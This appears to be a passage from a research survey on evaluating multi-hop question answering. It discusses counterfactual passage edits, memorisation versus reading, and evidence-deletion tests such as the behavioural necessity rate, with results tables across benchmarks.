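Mike Medavoy founded Orion, and a person who asked the question out of interest would want to know that, even though this answer has so far counted as wrong whenever the passages name Daniel Harlow. A search assistant that repeats every false statement it retrieves would be easy to mislead.

Some edits are so implausible that it is reasonable to reject them. Longpre and colleagues also tried replacing answers with ones of the wrong type, such as making the United Nations guard the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. They note that there may then be good reason to doubt the passage. When they replaced a number or date with a name, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions from its training set. Under the memorisation ratio, this counts as a failure to read, although T5 may have rejected the name because it was the wrong type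 of answer.

CRiT-QA scores the old answer as wrong, while Zhou and colleagues score it as right. A model that always believed the passages would do well on CRiT-QA and badly on Zhou and colleagues' test, even if it reasoned equally well on both.

An explicit instruction settles most of this dispute. If the model is told to use only the passages, "Daniel Harlow" is correct even though it is false in the real world, because the question is then about what the text says. "Mike Medavoy" is correct if the model is told to use its own knowledge and treat the document with caution. Jeripity Venkata gave recent models the same false sentences with each kind of instruction. The models followed the sentences nearly 100% of the time with the first kind and between 6% and 71% of the time with the second. An old-answer rate measured without a clear instruction therefore partly reflects how the model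 interpreted the task.

Even with a clear instruction, a model may follow the chain to Harlow, reject him, and give the old answer, so that answer does not necessarily show a failure of multi-step reasoning. An evaluator can identify such cases by asking the model to name the answer given in the passages and then say whether it is true.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes keeping both answers. Its method attaches a confidence to what the model remembers and makes the degree of trust in the passage an explicit setting. The model might then reply that the passages name Harlow but the founder was probably Medavoy, which would tell a user more than either name alone. Exact match would give this reply no credit under either answer key, so a benchmark that allowed such replies would need to score them differently.

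### The missing count on multi-hop benchmarks

None of the main benchmarks of altered multi-hop questions reports how often wrong answers repeat the original answer. Yun and colleagues give only EM and F1 for CRiT-QA. Tighidet and colleagues point out that CofCA's questions about invented facts have no real-world counterparts, so this count is impossible for its main comparison. In *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark, TKFQA, by swapping real names in tables, passages and databases, so that London might be in the United States. They tested 14 models on whether the answer and the chain of reasoning were correct, and on how much the order of the sources mattered, but did not report how often wrong answers repeated the original.

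The false-chain count from Tao and colleagues is the closest substitute, but it is weak evidence of whether models answered from memory. Their questions use new names, so little in them would prompt a model to recall the real facts. The background text also keeps some of the old names, so a model that gave an old answer could have copied it from the passages.

CRiT-QA is the best dataset for counting wrong answers that repeat real-world facts, because it keeps real names in its questions and MuSiQue supplies the original answer to each one. If Yun and colleagues saved their models' responses, they could score them against those original answers and their aliases without running any model again. The most useful responses are those from the stage with invented facts but no false chains. If Gemini 2.5 Pro gave real-world answers to many of the questions it began to miss at that stage, it was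 using recalled facts instead of the passages. If it mostly gave other names from the passages, it was misreading them or losing track of the chain. MuSiQue's answers to the intermediate steps would also help locate where a model relied on recall. For example, a response that begins with the real distributor of *UHF* shows recall at that step, whatever its final answer.

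## Do correct answers depend on every supporting passage?

Evaluators can also delete evidence instead of rewriting it. If they remove the passage that names Orion's founder and a model still answers "Mike Medavoy", the model did not need that passage. A high score is good after a sound rewrite, because the passages still support an answer, but it is a warning sign after a deletion, because the remaining passages should not support one.

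### Earlier deletion tests

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, used deletion to measure disconnected reasoning, in which a model reaches an answer without connecting the supporting facts. In their example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. If only one passage mentions a country's independence and its date, a model can answer "India" without finding out when the Cold War started.

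Trivedi and colleagues' test runs a model twice, leaving out a different one of the two supporting paragraphs each time, and keeps the answer in which the model was more confident. If that answer is right, the model could reach it without seeing the two paragraphs together. XLNet, a strong model of the time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points required seeing both paragraphs together. A much simpler model got about as many points that required both. Trivedi and colleagues warned that the test is unfair to a model that remembers the missing fact and connects it correctly to the other one.

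In the later *MuSiQue* paper, Trivedi and colleagues used the same method to compare benchmarks. Disconnected reasoning could reach an F1 of 68.8 on HotpotQA and 63.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but only 37.8 on MuSiQue. They made MuSiQue's unanswerable questions by choosing one hop at random and leaving its answer out of the passages. A model gets credit for its answer only if it correctly classifies both the answerable and the unanswerable version of the question.

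Under this rule, the scores of four trained models were 14 to 17 points lower than on the answerable questions alone. A model that read only one paragraph fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Some of the drop is due to the stricter scoring, which requires a model to get more decisions right. Some labels are also wrong. One of the researchers checked 50 examples and found that 45 were labeled correctly.

Each unanswerable version also contains some new distractors, which could affect a model's answer. *SELD* (2026) therefore adds a control version to each of the 2,417 pairs in MuSiQue's development set. The control has the same new distractors and number of passages as the unanswerable version, but keeps every supporting passage.

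### The behavioural necessity rate

Tao and colleagues, who work at Tencent and Peking University, applied deletion to current models in *REALHOP*. They first give a model all the passages. For each question it gets right, they delete the evidence for one hop, ask again, restore that evidence and move on to the next hop. The behavioural necessity rate (BNR) is the average share of these deletions that make the answer wrong:

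$$\mathrm{BNR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{n_i}{k_i}$$

Here *C* is the set of questions that the model answers correctly with all the evidence, *k*ᵢ is the number of hops in question *i*, and *n*ᵢ is the number of hops whose deletion makes the answer wrong.

Suppose a model answers three questions correctly. The first has two hops and both are necessary, the second has three and one is necessary, and the third has two and neither is necessary. The BNR is

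$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{0}{2}\right) = 44.4\%$$

Pooling all seven deletions would give 3/7, or 42.9%, because longer questions would then count for more.

Models that behave very differently can have the same BNR. On two-hop questions, a BNR of 50% could mean that half of the answers depend on both passages and half on neither. It could also mean that every answer depends on just one passage, as when a model skips the first hop and finds the only satirical novel in the text. In the second case, every answer would count as disconnected reasoning under the 2020 test but would score 50% on BNR.

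Shortening the text might change some answers regardless of what is deleted. To check this, Tao and colleagues run a length-matched control, which deletes background text of about the same length as the evidence deleted in the real test. On MuSiQue, the two deletions differ in length by at most five tokens or 5%, whichever is larger. If accuracy fell as far in the control as in the real test, the failures would be weak grounds for concluding that the answers depend on the evidence. They use the control as a separate check and do not subtract its result from the BNR.

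### Low rates on existing benchmarks

Tao and colleagues measured BNR for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of four other sets. Two of those four already contained false chains: FalseCoTQA, which adds them to MuSiQue questions, and Bhuiya and colleagues' plausible distractors for HotpotQA. The figures are averages over the three models.

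| | BNR | Accuracy, all evidence | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, one hop deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The control barely changes accuracy on the three standard benchmarks, so the models are reacting to the missing evidence and not to the shorter text. But most correct answers stay correct without that evidence. HotpotQA questions have two hops, so any question with a necessary hop counts as at least one half in the average. A BNR of 16.6% therefore means that at most a third of the correct answers had a necessary hop, and at least two thirds stayed correct after both deletions.

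MuSiQue's BNR is higher, at 27.4%, but still low. If every answer depended only on the passage that contains it, the mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions would give a BNR of about 41%. The measured rate is lower, so the models' answers often did not depend even on that passage.

The size of the deletions may explain part of the difference between benchmarks. Tao and colleagues deleted a whole supporting paragraph on MuSiQue but only the supporting sentences on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where the rest of the paragraph could still contain useful clues.

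Another test on HotpotQA found a larger effect. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave GPT-5.2 five retrieved passages per question and then removed one, preferably a supporting passage that the model had reported using. Accuracy fell from 69% to 48%, a loss of 30% of the original score, compared with 14% in Tao and colleagues' audit. The two tests used different models, but they also differed in how much text was removed, how the passage was chosen and how many passages were left. BNR therefore depends on the test procedure as well as the model, so rates from different procedures are not directly comparable.

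The rates are higher on the two sets with false chains. The models still do well on the plausible distractors when they have all the evidence, so adding false chains need not make a benchmark much harder for them. But when a supporting passage is deleted from an ordinary HotpotQA question, the right answer may be the only plausible one left in the text, while with a false chain the text also contains a plausible wrong answer.

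### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions to make every hop necessary. They first renamed the entities (Alan Reed became Evan Hale, for example) to keep a model from recalling the answer. In this example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript called *Winter Letters*, and the answer is Harbor Museum, which displays it.

They also split some relations into two statements that a reader must combine. For example, one sentence lists *Winter Letters* as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another gives Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. The plan requires such splits for at least half of a question's hops, including the last. However, the main test deletes the whole passage, so it doesn't show whether each statement is necessary.

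Finally, they added complete false chains for each hop. In a strict false chain, only the relation at the chosen hop is wrong. For the authorship hop, Evan's son might have translated a different manuscript, which another museum displays. A flexible chain can instead go wrong at a later hop. For example, a museum might store a manuscript but not display it. Every question has at least one complete strict chain per hop.

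On the rebuilt questions, the three models' average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Their accuracy with all the evidence was between 68.5% and 83.5%, 5 to 18 points lower than on the original questions. Tao and colleagues also recalculated BNR using only the questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, between 482 and 599 per model. BNR still rose by 67 to 70 points, so a change in which questions the models got right does not explain the increase.

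The rebuilt questions did not simply make the models sensitive to any deletion. The models kept 90% to 93% of their correct answers after the control, compared with about 6% after losing a supporting passage. The control failure rate was 7% to 10%, higher than the 2% to 3% on the original questions, so a small part of the new BNR may be noise.

The false chains also explain most of the remaining errors. About two thirds of the wrong answers given when all the evidence was present matched the answer at the end of a false chain. The true share may be higher, because exact matching misses paraphrases.

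### Which changes mattered

Tao and colleagues tested 73 MuSiQue questions in five versions to separate the effects of these changes. The second version has the new names and rewritten facts but no false chains. The third and fourth each add a different kind of false chain, and the fifth adds both.

| Average, % | Original | New names and facts | With flexible chains | With strict chains | With both |
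|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, six older models | 65.5 | 58.8 | 34.2 | 25.3 | 19.5 |
| Accuracy, three current models | 94.9 | 93.0 | 89.8 | 87.9 | 82.8 |
| BNR, three current models | 23.3 | 57.9 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 91.3 |

The new names and facts more than doubled the current models' BNR but lowered their accuracy by only about two points. If these models had relied on recalled answers that they could not find in the text, accuracy should have fallen much further. For most of these questions, the models could apparently answer from memory without a passage, but could also find the answer in the text when they had to. The sample is small, so two points is only one or two questions.

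Some of the rise in BNR is automatic, because the new answer is an invented name that should appear only in the evidence for the last hop, and a model that loses this evidence cannot produce it. Given the number of hops in the 73 questions, this alone would produce a BNR of about 41%. Any BNR above that must come from deleting earlier hops. On this estimate, deleting an earlier hop made the answer wrong only about 29% of the time when there were no false chains, and about 85% of the time when there were both kinds of false chain.

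So even when recall was impossible, the current models could usually skip an earlier hop, probably because only one museum or one manuscript fitted the question. Adding false chains made skipping much less likely to work, yet accuracy fell by only another 10 points, so on most questions the models could tell the true chain from the false ones when the evidence was complete. If a model still answers correctly after a passage is deleted, the passage was unnecessary, but the model may still have used it when it was there.

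The older models were much more vulnerable. In a larger comparison of 305 to 353 paired questions per model, six of them lost between 25.3 and 47.9 points on the rebuilt versions. GPT-4o fell from 62.6% to 17.8%, and DeepSeek R1 from 79.3% to 31.5%. Tao and colleagues did not measure BNR for these models. They write that the falls show the questions became harder, but do not by themselves establish that the models relied on shortcuts in the originals. For example, a model could have followed every hop of an original question and still confused "wrote" with "translated" in the rebuilt one.

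Among the three current models, how far accuracy falls has little to do with how much a model depends on the evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the lowest BNR on the original MuSiQue questions, at 25.2%, but lost the least accuracy on the rebuilt ones.

### How a correct answer survives a deletion

The most obvious way a model can answer correctly without a supporting passage is from memory. A model that can answer the *UHF* question with no passages can also answer it with one missing. A model may also remember only the fact in the missing passage. If passage A is removed but the model knows that Orion distributed *UHF*, it can combine that fact with passage B and name Medavoy. It has then reasoned across two hops, even though passage A counts as unnecessary under BNR.

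The deleted fact may also appear somewhere else. Tao and colleagues ran a second audit on 81 questions from FRAMES and found BNRs of only 6.6% to 8.1%. FRAMES links its questions to Wikipedia articles but does not mark the evidence for each hop, so a language model chose a quotation for each one. The articles were up to 24,000 characters long, so the same fact could easily remain in other words after the quotation was deleted. After they rebuilt the questions, the rates rose to between 88.9% and 89.9%.

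Guessing also helps, especially on comparison questions with two options. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the supplied text was insufficient. They attribute most of these correct answers to recall, but some remained after they excluded questions that the model could answer without any text. In some cases, the missing link could be inferred from the wording of the question. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text does not connect the game to the Mickey Mouse series, but the game's title makes the connection easy to infer.

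Some of the original questions were never fully supported. *Panini* (2026) labelled 153 of 919 MuSiQue questions and 94 of 1,000 2WikiMultihopQA questions as unanswerable from their source documents, after comparing answers from several language-model agents and reviewing the inconsistencies by hand. Reasons included missing evidence, annotation errors and ambiguity. If a supporting passage never stated the fact it was supposed to supply, a model that gives the reference answer does not need that passage, and deleting it will lower the measured BNR.

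The prompt can also affect the results. Tao and colleagues told the models to give only the answer and did not offer "unanswerable" as an option. When Zhang and colleagues offered that option and supplied no documents, most of their models chose "unanswerable", and accuracy on MuSiQue was close to zero. In Jenkins and colleagues' test, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash answered some MuSiQue questions correctly without passages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their models rely on the documents, but a model that declines to answer may still be able to produce the correct answer.

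Letting a model decline to answer might have less effect when only one passage is missing. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it was given no retrieved text, but only 18.6% when it was given some, even though that text was often insufficient. An evaluator could measure the effect on BNR by running the same deletions with and without the option to decline.

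Deleting passages one at a time can also miss that an answer depends on having at least one of the two. Suppose a model can name the founder of Orion from its training data, but not the distributor of *UHF*. If passage B is deleted, passage A still identifies Orion as the distributor, and the model can supply Medavoy's name. If only passage A is deleted, the model can answer with the one company founder named in the remaining text. The model fails only when both passages are deleted.

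| After deleting A | After deleting B | After deleting both | BNR for the question | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 100% | The model needs both passages |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 50% | It skips or remembers the first hop |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0% | Either passage is enough, with help from memory or a cue |
| Right | Right | Right | 0% | It recalls the answer, guesses it or finds it elsewhere |

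Jain and Vedam found the third pattern in 7 of the 51 HotpotQA questions they gave Qwen-3 8B. Removing one supporting passage lowered F1 by about 20 points on average, and removing both lowered it by 49. BNR gives the last two rows the same score, although the model depends on the supplied evidence in only one of them. Deleting all the supporting passages together would distinguish the two cases.

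### What a high rate leaves open

When the BNR is high, most correct answers depend on the evidence for most hops. This rules out recall of the final answer as the main source of those answers and makes it unlikely that the model was skipping hops. A high BNR does not show how the model used the evidence. To answer the question about Evan Hale's son, the model might go from the father to the son, then to the manuscript, then to the museum. It might also start from each museum and reject those whose manuscript has the wrong author, or choose the chain whose wording best matches the question. A deletion could make any of these three methods fail. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that BNR does not measure whether a model used a hop internally.

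A model can also have a high BNR and still fail often, because BNR covers only the questions that the model gets right. Tao and colleagues built 216 further questions into documents of roughly 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. Qwen 3.7 Max answered only 26.9% of them correctly in the run used for BNR, yet its BNR was 96.5%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest accuracy of the 16 models tested, averaging 82.6% over three runs.

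After a deletion, one model may detect that a link is missing, while another follows a false chain to the wrong museum. Both failures raise BNR equally. Tao and colleagues counted the false endpoints only among answers given with all the evidence. Counting them after each deletion as well, and letting the models report missing evidence, would show how often a model that depends on a passage also detects its absence.
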